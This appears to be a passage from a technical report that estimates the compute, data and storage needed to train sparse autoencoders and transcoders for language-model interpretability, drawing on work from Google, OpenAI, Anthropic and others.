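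Sharing activations across layers also reduces the training time per transcoder. Training a transcoder on a single layer took about three hours, while each transcoder in the full sets took 49 minutes. With sparse routines, running the model takes about three times as much arithmetic as training one transcoder, so spreading that run over 34 layers saves most of the time.

### Sixteen million tokens or seventeen billion?

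Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a transcoder with 131,072 latents for every MLP of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to detect faulty reasoning steps from the pattern of active latents. They used 32 H200s and made four passes over 10 billion tokens of text. The loss mostly stopped falling after about 4,000 steps, at a batch size of 4,096.

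The batch size more likely counts passages of text than tokens. If it counted tokens, the loss would have flattened after only 16 million of them, but four passes through the text would take nearly 10 million steps, with each chip handling 32 tokens at a time. At an assumed 1,024 tokens per passage, the whole training takes about 9,500 steps, and the loss flattened after 4,000 steps, or 17 billion tokens. The learning rate was still rising at that point, since the team increased it throughout the first half of training, so the schedule may account for some of the flattening. The loss curve is therefore poor evidence that wide dictionaries need little data.

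The budget was not small either. Each transcoder trained on 40 billion tokens, counting repeats, which is two and a half times Gemma Scope's longest run. By the 12dM rule, training all 32 took 8.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or 1.1% of pretraining compute. That is more than five times the 0.2% estimated for all 256 Llama Scope dictionaries, which probably trained on only 0.8 or 1.6 billion tokens each. A further training pass over a million chat conversations did not consistently change how well the method found errors.

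### Dictionaries for pennies

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained each dictionary in *DLM-Scope* on 150 million tokens. They studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right, and trained matching dictionaries on two ordinary models for comparison. Each model has 36 dictionaries of about 16,000 latents, covering six layers at six sparsity settings. A dictionary takes up 449 or 512 MB, depending on the model's width, and these sizes are consistent with 32-bit storage. A dictionary for every layer of a 32-layer model would take up about 17 GB.

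The dictionaries worked well enough for steering, in which researchers add a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream to push the text towards a concept. But all of them had the same budget, so the results can't show whether longer training would have helped.

| Dictionaries | Latents | Tokens each | Training FLOPs (12dM) | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, five sets of 34 transcoders | 262,144 | 490 million | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.7% |
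| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 32 transcoders | 131,072 | 40 billion | 8.2 × 10²¹ | 1.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, 36 SAEs on six layers | 16,384 | 150 million | 4.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0006% |

The last row assumes 15 trillion pretraining tokens for Llama 3 8B. A smaller model and a shorter training run reduce the cost further. Training six dictionaries of 16,384 latents each together on 50 million tokens, at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, would take 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, including running the model up to that layer. An A100 at half its peak speed would finish in 25 minutes, which costs less than a dollar at $2 an hour.

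### Similar scores, different latents

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens at one layer each of Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-8B and Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and came in four designs.

Training on fewer tokens barely worsened reconstruction. The team put each dictionary's output back into the model and scored how well the model predicted text, with 1 for the original activations and 0 for activations set to zero. On Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens scored on average 0.005 to 0.007 lower than those trained on 500 million, and at 25 million the gap was 0.002. Automatic ratings of how well a description predicts a latent's activity were 0.02 to 0.03 lower at 5 million tokens and at most 0.006 lower at 50 million.

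More training data led to worse scores on the test for absorption, which happens when a latent for a general concept stays inactive because a more specific latent encodes that concept in its place. For example, an "animal" latent may fail to respond to "cat". In the designs that use a ReLU and a sparsity penalty, dictionaries trained on 500 million tokens scored 0.098 worse than those trained on 5 million. Several other tests showed no clear trend, but for some designs the team compared only four configurations, too few to detect modest differences.

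How much compute this saves is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues write that they fixed the number of training steps and used each selected activation once. At their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations last 2,400 steps and 500 million last 244,000, so the two statements can't both be true. If they repeated activations, the small budgets reduced the data needed but not the compute for training the dictionaries.

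The individual latents changed much more than the scores. The team paired the latents of each small-budget dictionary one to one with those of the 500-million-token version. They counted a latent as recovered if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in both cases.

| Model | Design | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
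|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

BatchTopK is a form of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents per token over a batch instead of the number for each token. In both designs, recovery was still rising at 50 million tokens, long after reconstruction had levelled off.

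Interpreting these percentages requires a comparison between two 500-million-token dictionaries trained from different random weights, because some latents would differ even then. The percentages may also overstate how well the dictionaries match. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the dictionaries started from the same random weights, in which case some latents may match because neither copy changed much during training.

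Shabalin and Piotrowski varied the starting weights on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. With 490 million training tokens, about 30% of the latents in a TopK transcoder with 32,000 latents reappeared in a second run, but only 8% did in one with 262,144. In a JumpReLU transcoder with 262,144 latents, trained on 400 million tokens, about a quarter reappeared. The choice of method can therefore greatly affect how many latents reappear, and a larger token budget alone may not make a dictionary reliable.

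### Rare features and idle latents

The best argument for long training is that short runs can miss rare features with little effect on reconstruction scores. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens will appear about 15 times in 150 million tokens and 800 times in 8 billion, and 15 examples are hardly enough for a dictionary to learn a direction.

Evidence from word pairs is suggestive but inconclusive. For each of 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best latent and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the pair. It did for 76% of pairs with Google's transcoders for Gemma 3 4B, but for only 3% with their own TopK transcoders for Qwen3-4B. Google probably trained for much longer. However, each pair appeared at least 3,000 times in a billion tokens of web text, so a 490-million-token run on similar text would include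 it well over a thousand times. Changing the training objective also raised the 3% to 22% without more tokens. A shortage of examples therefore can't explain most of the gap.

Short runs also leave many latents undertrained. By the end of training, latents that matched a neuron had almost no similarity to their random starting directions. The others had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with theirs, compared with close to zero for unrelated directions in this model. Longer training would presumably move them further.

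The comparisons here don't support another common argument for longer training, that it leaves fewer dead latents, meaning latents that never activate. In a 262,144-latent TopK transcoder from the 490-million-token runs, 99% of latents activated at least once in a sample of text. For one of Google's transcoders of the same size at the same layer, the figure was 67%, though on a different sample. The designs also differ, and TopK tends to leave fewer dead latents. Transcoders also had fewer dead latents, and reached the same loss sooner, when Shabalin and Piotrowski set each latent's initial encoder direction to that of a neuron. This required almost no extra compute.

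There is direct evidence that short training can produce useful transcoders. KL divergence measures how much a model's predictions change when transcoders replace its MLPs, so lower is better. It was 0.77 for the short-trained transcoder with 64 active latents, compared with 4.59 and 1.23 for two of Google's, which average 47 and 154 active latents. The short-trained transcoder had an advantage because the test text came from the same collection as its training data, but it is clearly a reasonable substitute.

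A few tens of millions of tokens seem to be enough to train a dictionary of ordinary width for reconstruction, steering or a first look at a model, although very wide dictionaries need more. Researchers drawing conclusions from particular latents should train longer and train a second dictionary from different starting weights. Two runs of 500 million tokens take an eighth of the compute of one 8-billion-token run, and comparing the two shorter runs shows which latents appear in both.

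### One dictionary for several layers

Training fewer dictionaries also saves compute. Residual-stream activations at neighbouring layers are similar, so one dictionary can serve several layers. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Group-SAE* on three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters.

They first measured the average angle between the activations of every pair of layers, using 10 million tokens. Starting with each layer in its own group, they repeatedly merged the two closest groups, defining the distance between two groups as the largest angle between a layer in one and a layer in the other. They chose the smallest number of groups for which the largest distance within each group, averaged over all groups, stayed below 0.2. The last layer always got its own dictionary because its activations behave differently.

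If A is the compute for generating activations, T the compute for training one dictionary, L the number of layers and G the number of groups, the share of compute saved is

1 − (A + G × T) / (A + L × T).

Ghilardi and colleagues trained dictionaries with 32,768 latents for Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. Training one dictionary takes about 0.8 billion FLOPs per token, and running the model takes 2 billion. Training eight dictionaries instead of 16 would therefore save 43% of the compute, slightly less than half because the model has to be run either way. The team reports savings of up to 50%.

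Grouping reportedly reduces reconstruction quality only slightly and leaves the latents about as easy to interpret as before. It also did better than spending the same compute on a smaller dictionary for every layer. On the three models, grouped dictionaries failed to reproduce 10.8%, 13.8% and 18.2% of the variance, compared with 11.5%, 14.6% and 18.8% for the smaller ones. Putting reconstructions back into the model raised its prediction loss by about 6% with grouped dictionaries and by 7% to 8% with the smaller ones. Evenly spaced groups worked nearly as well as angle-based ones, and on the smallest model they raised the prediction loss less. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from sharing a dictionary among neighbouring layers, rather than from how the groups are chosen.

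Each grouped dictionary trained on a billion activations drawn at random from its layers, so each layer in a group of four supplied only about 250 million. Grouping reduces the data per layer as well as the number of dictionaries, and this reduction in data may cause part of any loss in quality.

The method is less useful for a suite built for circuit analysis. Ghilardi and colleagues tested it only on the residual stream, and there is less reason to expect the outputs of separate attention or MLP blocks to resemble each other. It suits transcoders even less, because each MLP computes a different function. Among Gemma Scope's 131,072-latent dictionaries for the 9B model, halving the number trained on the residual stream would lower the compute at one sparsity setting from 1.34% of pretraining compute to about 1.1%.

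## OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder and the price of more latents

The savings described so far come from training fewer dictionaries or training each one for less time. The resources needed also depend on how many latents each dictionary has, and the best evidence on this comes from OpenAI. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on one layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the model, and on layer 8 of the small model GPT-2. They trained the largest, a GPT-4 SAE with 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens.

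OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width or its pretraining compute, so estimating the compute for that run takes two assumptions. Suppose GPT-4 is as wide as GPT-3, at 12,288, and its pretraining took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, roughly what outside analysts have estimated. The 12dM rule then gives

12 × 12,288 × 16 × 10⁶ × 40 × 10⁹ = 9.4 × 10²² FLOPs,

which is about 0.5% of GPT-4's pretraining compute and 1.4 times the compute for the whole first Gemma Scope suite. The dictionary would have about 390 billion parameters, more than twice as many as GPT-3, and fill 0.8 TB at 16 bits. Storing each of its training activations once would take about a petabyte.

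### What ten times the compute buys

The paper's first chart plots reconstruction error against training compute. The error is the squared difference between activation and reconstruction, divided by the squared difference from always guessing the average activation. An error of 0.3 therefore means that the dictionary fails to reproduce 30% of the variance. The compute axis has labels from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and the fitted curve is

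L = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084),

where C is the fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

| Share of GPT-4's pretraining compute | Error on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.41 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.35 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.31 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.27 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 |

Using ten times the compute lowers the error by only 12% to 14%. Halving the part of the error that depends on compute would take about 3,800 times as much compute. If the trend held that far, using all of GPT-4's pretraining compute on this one layer would still leave an error of 0.15. This is a very long extrapolation, though, and the smallest dictionaries depart from the trend even within the chart.

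The constant 0.09 is an error that no amount of compute removes. The team did not expect to need this constant, since a large enough dictionary can reconstruct any activation perfectly, but including it made the curve fit much better. They suspect that some parts of activations have little or no structure. In a test on random noise with 768 dimensions, doubling the number of latents reduced the error by only about 3%, compared with about 16% for GPT-2 activations of similar dimension.

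### Two ways to set the budget

The curve comes from choosing the number of latents and training tokens that give the lowest error for a given amount of compute, a rule developers also use for language models. Anthropic did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports that the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. The alternative is to fix the number of latents and train until the error almost stops falling.

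Gao and colleagues call the lowest-error rule "arguably unprincipled" for dictionaries. Users want a language model's predictions, so a lower prediction error makes it a better product. But people train a dictionary for its latents and don't need its reconstructions, because the model's own activations are already available. Reconstruction error is also a poor way to compare dictionaries of different sizes. A larger dictionary has more ways to pick its few active latents, so it can reach a lower error even if its latents are no more meaningful. In the extreme case, an infinitely large dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent per token, without explaining any of them.

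Training to convergence avoids stopping while the latents are still changing quickly, but it takes more compute than the reduction in error alone would justify. Gao and colleagues think the ideal budget lies between the two. They didn't have enough compute to train the 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence, so they left it out of their results for converged dictionaries.

### Twice the latents, three times the compute

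The number of tokens needed for convergence grew as about n^0.6 for GPT-2 and n^0.65 for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents. Compute per token is proportional to n, by the 12dM rule. Multiplying the two gives total compute that grows as

n × n^0.65 = n^1.65.

Doubling the latents therefore multiplies the compute by 2^1.65, or 3.1, and using ten times as many latents multiplies it by 45. With GPT-2's exponent, doubling the latents multiplies the compute by 3.0.

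These exponents are approximate because the number of tokens to convergence depends on the learning rate, and the team tried only a few. At one dictionary size, the number ranged from 2.0 to 7.9 billion across those rates. In GPT-2, dictionaries for earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens than those for later ones.

The factor of three also excludes the compute for running the language model, which grows only with the number of tokens. Running Llama 3.1 8B takes two and a half times as much compute per token as training a dictionary of 131,072 latents for it. If GPT-4's exponent applied to Llama, doubling the latents would only double the total compute for a dictionary with its own run of the model, but would nearly triple it for a suite of hundreds of dictionaries that share one run.

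Gao and colleagues explain why the trend must eventually break. Each token mainly trains the k latents active on it, so t training tokens give each of the n latents an average of k × t / n examples. If t grows only as n^0.65, this average falls by 22% each time n doubles and approaches zero. At some size, tokens will have to grow roughly in proportion to latents, and each doubling of latents will then take four times the compute. The largest run was still far from that point for the average latent. With 32 active latents per token, 40 billion tokens would give each latent about 80,000 examples on average, although rare latents would get far fewer.

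Storage may already grow in proportion to dictionary size. In experiments on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* found that the number of different activations needed roughly doubled with each doubling of the latents. In the fitted law, the number of times those activations can usefully be repeated also falls by about 30% with each doubling of the latents.

In tests on GPT-2, up to 90% of a large dictionary's latents died, meaning they stopped activating, when the team did nothing to prevent it. At 90%, the dictionary takes ten times as much compute and storage per working latent. To reduce the number of dead latents, the team used the extra loss term for reviving them and started each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. With both measures, only 7% of the 16 million latents were dead.

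### Skipping the inactive latents

OpenAI's routines for skipping zeros leave only the encoder's forward pass dense. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) lists the other five calculations in a training step: the decoder's forward pass and the gradients for the two matrices, the latents, and the bias subtracted from the input. Only the k active latents contribute to the reconstruction or receive a gradient from it, so the decoder's forward pass and the gradients for the matrices and latents each need about 2dk operations per token instead of 2dM. With 32 active latents out of 131,072, that is 4,096 times fewer. For the bias, the program can sum the gradients over a batch and multiply by the encoder matrix once. Leaving one of the six calculations dense gives a theoretical limit of a sixfold saving, but the appendix to Gao and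 colleagues' paper doesn't measure the routines' effect separately. It reports that a naive program can be ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes, but that figure includes their work on splitting the dictionary across chips. Gao and colleagues did find that the encoder's forward pass took up much of the remaining compute.

A sixfold saving would lower the estimate for the 16-million-latent run from 0.5% of GPT-4's pretraining compute to 0.08%. The exponent would stay at 1.65 because the remaining computation still grows in proportion to the number of latents.

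Mudide and colleagues also reduced the encoder's compute by borrowing the mixture-of-experts design. They divided the dictionary into smaller ones, called experts, and trained a router to send each activation to just one. With eight experts, training takes about an eighth of the compute per token for the same total number of latents. On layer 8 of GPT-2, these dictionaries often reached the same error as ordinary ones with about a tenth of the compute.

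Dividing a dictionary among experts saves compute but increases storage, because the divided dictionary needs more latents to reach the same error. Different experts often have to learn the same feature, and 5% to 10% of latents had a near-duplicate. The method also works less well at some of the sites that a full suite covers. Dividing the dictionary lowered the explained variance only from 96.1% to 95.5% for the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, but from 78.2% to 73.3% for the MLP output at layer 8 of GPT-2. The attention output showed a similar loss to the MLP output. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that the encoder pass within each chosen expert is still dense.

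### What a doubling buys

Gao and colleagues fitted a second law to GPT-4 dictionaries trained to convergence, with the number of latents n and active latents k as its inputs:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

For 32 active latents this simplifies to

L = 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20.

The table combines this law with the growth in compute. It also compares the errors with those for Llama 3.1 8B, where each dictionary also had 32 active latents but was trained on a fixed 1.28 billion tokens.

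| Latents | Compute to convergence, GPT-4 (relative) | Error, GPT-4 | Error, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 32,768 | 3.1 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 65,536 | 9.8 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 131,072 | 31 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

Each doubling of the number of latents removes about 6% of the error for GPT-4 and 6% to 8% for Llama. A doubling helps a little more when more latents are active. With 256 active latents, going from 131,072 to 262,144 latents would remove 7% of the error.

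The constant term is again the least reliable part of the fit. It is 0.20 for 32 active latents and 0.16 for 512, the highest setting tested, but the compute curve levels off at 0.09. The two fits can't both be right, so neither can reliably predict how well a far larger dictionary would perform.

OpenAI's choice of layer also affects the result. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested how error falls with dictionary size in 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries, covering the residual stream at all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. At 50 active latents, OpenAI's law has an exponent of 0.181. The Gemma exponents came within about 0.03 of this at the same relative depth, which is close given the different models and training methods. However, that depth was a peak, and exponents were lower in the middle layers, where reconstruction is also hardest, so extra latents there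 reduce error less. Google had trained larger dictionaries on more tokens, so these exponents partly reflect longer training. Even so, the differences between layers are a good reason not to apply one layer's law to a whole model.

### Larger models need more latents

Gao and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture, some pretrained with about a millionth of its compute. With 32 active latents, larger models needed more total latents to reach the same error, and adding latents reduced their error more slowly. Dictionaries with 32,768 latents also reconstructed the larger of two open models less accurately. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, the best explained variance at that size was 79.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 74.3% for Qwen3-8B.

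To test the 16-million-latent dictionary, the team replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the dictionary's reconstructions. The model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. On the more common scale, which Ghosh and colleagues also used, the same dictionary scored 0.982 out of 1. That scale overstates quality because its baseline is zeroing the residual stream, which ruins the model's predictions and makes almost any reconstruction look good by comparison. Small differences on it, such as those between short and long training, may therefore matter more than they appear.

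OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggests that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may take billions or trillions of latents. By the n^1.65 rule, a billion-latent dictionary for one site at one layer would take about 900 times the compute of the 16-million-latent run. Under the earlier assumptions, that is more than four times GPT-4's pretraining compute, or about 70% of it with ideal sparse routines. These estimates are probably too low, because the 16-million-latent run had not converged.

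More latents may not mean proportionally more features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled features that vary continuously, such as a position on a circle. A dictionary can keep lowering its error by covering a common feature like this with ever more latents, each for a narrower stretch, instead of learning rarer features. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. It is unknown whether real dictionaries behave this way. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial features that also varied in strength, as real ones may, the error stopped falling early and the dictionaries did not use up latents this way. Gao and colleagues' tests are also fairly encouraging, because larger dictionaries were generally better at recovering known features and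 simple patterns of tokens explained their latents better.

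## Anthropic's estimates for Claude and for Gemma 2

In May 2024, two months before Gemma Scope, Anthropic published dictionaries for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized production model. It warned that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model. In 2025, Anthropic estimated the compute needed for a dictionary covering all the MLP blocks of Gemma 2 9B, which works out to less than 2% of pretraining compute. This estimate doesn't contradict the earlier warning, because it is for a fixed number of latents rather than for finding everything the model represents.

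### Three dictionaries on one layer

The three SAEs in *Scaling Monosemanticity* read the residual stream halfway through the model and have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents are active on a token, and the reconstructions explain at least 65% of the variance.

As OpenAI did for its compute curve, Anthropic looked for the mix of latents and training steps that gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. This loss fell roughly as a power law with compute, and Anthropic used the analysis to choose the number of steps for the 34-million-latent run. The best learning rate also fell as compute increased, and Anthropic extrapolated that trend to set the learning rates for the larger runs.

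The loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active latents. The team had "little confidence" that it was the best quantity to minimise, but dictionaries with low loss tended to be interpretable.

Many latents in the larger dictionaries never became useful. Anthropic counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents | Dead | Working latents |
|---|---|---|
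| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

Anthropic's largest dictionary has eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many working ones. OpenAI's 16-million-latent dictionary is half the size of Anthropic's largest, but only 7% of its latents are dead, so about 15 million work. Some of the latents Anthropic counted as dead may just activate rarely. A latent that responds to something found once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of staying inactive through a 10-million-token sample.

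Anthropic did not report the compute for these runs as a share of pretraining compute. It also withheld the model's size and left the units off some charts, so outsiders can only guess. In the forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, Robert AIZI (2024) assumed a width of about 12,000, as in GPT-3, and was reasonably confident that it was no more than 30,000. A commenter on the post thought Sonnet was closer to Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, which has a width of about 8,200.

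If the comment is right, then at a width of 8,192 the largest dictionary would have 550 billion parameters, about eight times as many as the model, for one site at one layer. If the model was also trained on 15 trillion tokens, training this dictionary would reach 1% of pretraining compute after 19 billion tokens. The actual number of tokens is unknown.

### Concepts without a latent

Claude 3 Sonnet listed all the London boroughs when Anthropic asked it to, and it could name tens of streets in many of them. The 34-million-latent dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

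To search for a concept, the team gave the model a short prompt that named the concept and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude then described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. This test can miss a latent that ranks below the top five or has a poor description, so 60% is probably a slight underestimate. A dictionary can also keep information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

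The team then compared how often a concept occurs in text with whether a dictionary had a latent for it. It tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), all single words with few other meanings. Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents, and this threshold was similar across the four categories. For the largest dictionary, it was a little less than once in 12 million words or tokens. When the team rescaled frequency by the number of working latents, the results for all three dictionaries fell on roughly the same curve.

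This is good evidence that larger dictionaries reach rarer concepts, at least for concrete nouns. But it comes from only three dictionaries on one layer of one model. It is also unclear whether the frequency rule depends on the dictionary's training data or the model's, because Anthropic used much the same kind of text for both. A concept may lack a latent because it was too rare in the dictionary's data, or because it was too rare in the model's data for the model to represent it clearly. If the dictionary's data determines which concepts get latents, a team could add text about the concepts it cares about instead of training a larger dictionary. A comment under AIZI's post recommends this, and reports that a dictionary trained only on chess data had only chess features.

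### From 12 million to a billion

*Scaling Monosemanticity* extrapolates the frequency rule well beyond its measurements. Finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens should take a dictionary with about a billion working latents, 85 times as many as the paper's largest dictionary had. If each latent also needs a fixed number of examples, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents.

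Compute would then grow with the square of the number of latents. If the share of dead latents stayed the same, going from 12 million to a billion working latents would take about 7,000 times the compute of the largest run. With the exponent of 1.65 that OpenAI measured, instead of 2, it would take about 1,500 times the compute.

Anthropic presents the claim about total compute as a judgement, with no calculation behind it. The hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model shows what it would take to make it true. With a billion latents, training a dictionary takes

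12 × 8,192 × 10⁹ = 9.8 × 10¹³ FLOPs per token,

which is 234 times as much as pretraining the model on that token. After 64 billion tokens, one dictionary would have used as much compute as the model's entire pretraining. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would have appeared only 64 times by then. If the model has 80 layers, doing the same at each of them would take 80 times the pretraining compute, or 13 times with ideal sparse routines.

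So Anthropic's claim is easily true if the goal is a separate latent for every concept that rare. Anthropic concluded that the field needed much more efficient algorithms. It suggested mixture-of-experts dictionaries, which Mudide and colleagues later built, and methods that learn rare features from less data.

### Is there a full set to find?

The claim assumes that a model has a definite number of features. The paper gives no estimate of that number and no way to tell when all the features have been found, and it questions whether that is "even the right frame".

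The three dictionaries give mixed evidence on whether adding latents brings a dictionary closer to covering everything. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This splitting could go on indefinitely, since there is always a narrower topic. But the larger dictionaries also have latents about earthquakes with no nearby match in the smallest. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask likewise found that some latents in a larger dictionary carry new information, while others re-express what a smaller one already captured. Only the latents with new information increase coverage, so the total number of latents is a poor measure of it.

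AIZI doubted that dictionaries reliably find any particular feature. He took 22 safety-related latents that Anthropic had listed for its smallest dictionary, looked for counterparts in the list for the largest, and found seven. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic never presented its lists as complete. A commenter on his post gave 80% odds that a search of the whole dictionary would find at least some of the missing ones.

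Another comment was "pretty skeptical" that scaling up SAEs would find all the features, at least if the word "feature" is to mean something. Others tried to estimate how many latents a 70-billion-parameter model might need:

- **8.5 million**, if the dictionary should have about as many parameters as the model. This is 70 billion divided by the width of about 8,200. It counts one direction per latent, so a real SAE of this size, with an encoder and a decoder, would have twice the model's parameters.
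- **67 million**, if a model can represent roughly as many things as the square of its width.
- **500 million**, if the model has memorised 6 billion bits and each latent accounts for 12 of them. The same comment doubts that SAEs would work with so many latents.

The comments are sometimes unclear about whether a number applies to one layer or the whole model, which makes a large difference to compute. The table gives each estimate as a share of pretraining compute, assuming 80 layers, 16 billion tokens per dictionary and 15 trillion pretraining tokens.

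| Latents | Share if this is the total for all layers | Share if every layer needs this many |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 million | 0.2% | 17% |
| 67 million | 1.7% | 134% |
| 500 million | 12% | 1,000% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 2,000% |

A total of 8.5 million latents would give each layer about 106,000, close to the number in Gemma Scope's and Llama Scope's larger dictionaries. If that total is right, the existing suites are already about the right size. Under these assumptions, Anthropic's claim holds only if every layer needs more than about 50 million latents. A 34-million-latent dictionary at every layer would take about two thirds of pretraining compute, and a dictionary of that size on Claude 3 Sonnet had no latents for two fifths of the London boroughs.

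Little evidence supports any of these estimates. The borough test suggests that 8.5 million latents for the whole model are too few for anyone who wants one for each named place, but someone who wants to monitor a few kinds of behaviour may need far fewer.

### Writing to every later layer

By 2025 Anthropic was training dictionaries that covered whole models, to analyze their circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, which Google later trained for its two smallest Gemma 3 models. Each latent helps predict the MLP output at its own layer and every later one. In an ordinary set of transcoders, a feature that persists through ten layers may need ten latents. A cross-layer transcoder can represent it with one, which makes the resulting circuits much shorter.

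The price is a separate decoder direction for every layer a latent writes to. In a model with L layers and M latents per layer, latents in the first layer need L decoder directions, those in the second need L − 1, and those in the last need one. The decoder parameters add up to

d × M × (L + (L − 1) + … + 1) = d × M × L(L + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of depth. Doubling the number of layers doubles the latents and also roughly doubles the average number of layers each one writes to. The encoders need only d × M × L parameters, since each latent still reads from one place.

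Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute for training cross-layer transcoders on two of Google's models. If F is the total number of latents, the parameter count is F × d × (1 + (L + 1)/2). For Gemma 2 2B this gives

2 million × 2,304 × 14.5 = 67 billion parameters,

and training on a billion tokens at 6 FLOPs per parameter takes 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 |
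| Latents in all layers | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Parameters (calculated) | 67 billion | 403 billion |
| FLOPs, Anthropic's estimate | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| FLOPs, calculated | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 7.3 × 10²¹ |
| H100-hours, Anthropic's estimate | 210 | 3,844 |
| Share of pretraining, from Anthropic's FLOPs | 1.2% | 1.6% |

The calculated totals are about 5% above Anthropic's, which rounding in the latent counts could explain. The H100 is an Nvidia chip about as fast as the H200. At the same assumed price of $3 an hour, training would cost about $630 for the smaller model and $11,500 for the larger.

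The shares are low mainly because the dictionaries are trained on few tokens. With the 8 billion tokens used for most Gemma Scope dictionaries, the share for the 9B model would be about 4%. Ordinary transcoders with the same number of latents, trained on the original 3 billion tokens, would take 0.15%, about a tenth as much as the cross-layer version.

But cross-layer transcoders need fewer latents, so comparing designs at the same number of latents puts them at a disadvantage. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with equal training compute, cross-layer transcoders did better than ordinary transcoders on some measures and about as well on others. Groups that find ordinary transcoders easier to build can still get useful circuits from them.

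Even the best results were far from a complete account of a model. When the team replaced the MLP blocks of a small 18-layer model with its largest transcoder for that model, the most likely next token stayed the same for half of the test prompts. The test included only cases where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The team left the attention blocks unchanged, and the method doesn't explain why attention moves information from one token to another.

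### The bill for a production model

The Gemma figures are estimates for outside groups that want to copy the method. Anthropic's own largest run, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, trained 30 million latents on about 16 billion tokens, which is six times the latents and just over five times the tokens of the estimate for Gemma 2 9B. If Haiku had the same width and depth as Gemma 2 9B, the run would have taken about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 123,000 H100-hours, which is half of what Google used to pretrain the 9B model. Anthropic hasn't published Haiku's dimensions or pretraining compute, so the run's compute as a share of Haiku's own pretraining could be much higher or lower.

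The estimates in H100-hours assume that chips run at half their peak speed, which may be hard to reach. The team splits the latents across many chips, and each chip computes what its latents contribute to the prediction. The chips then add their results over the network. A cross-layer transcoder predicts the MLP outputs of every layer at once, so for the same amount of arithmetic per chip, its chips send L times as much data as those running an ordinary transcoder. With 42 layers, a slow network would leave the chips idle while they wait for data.

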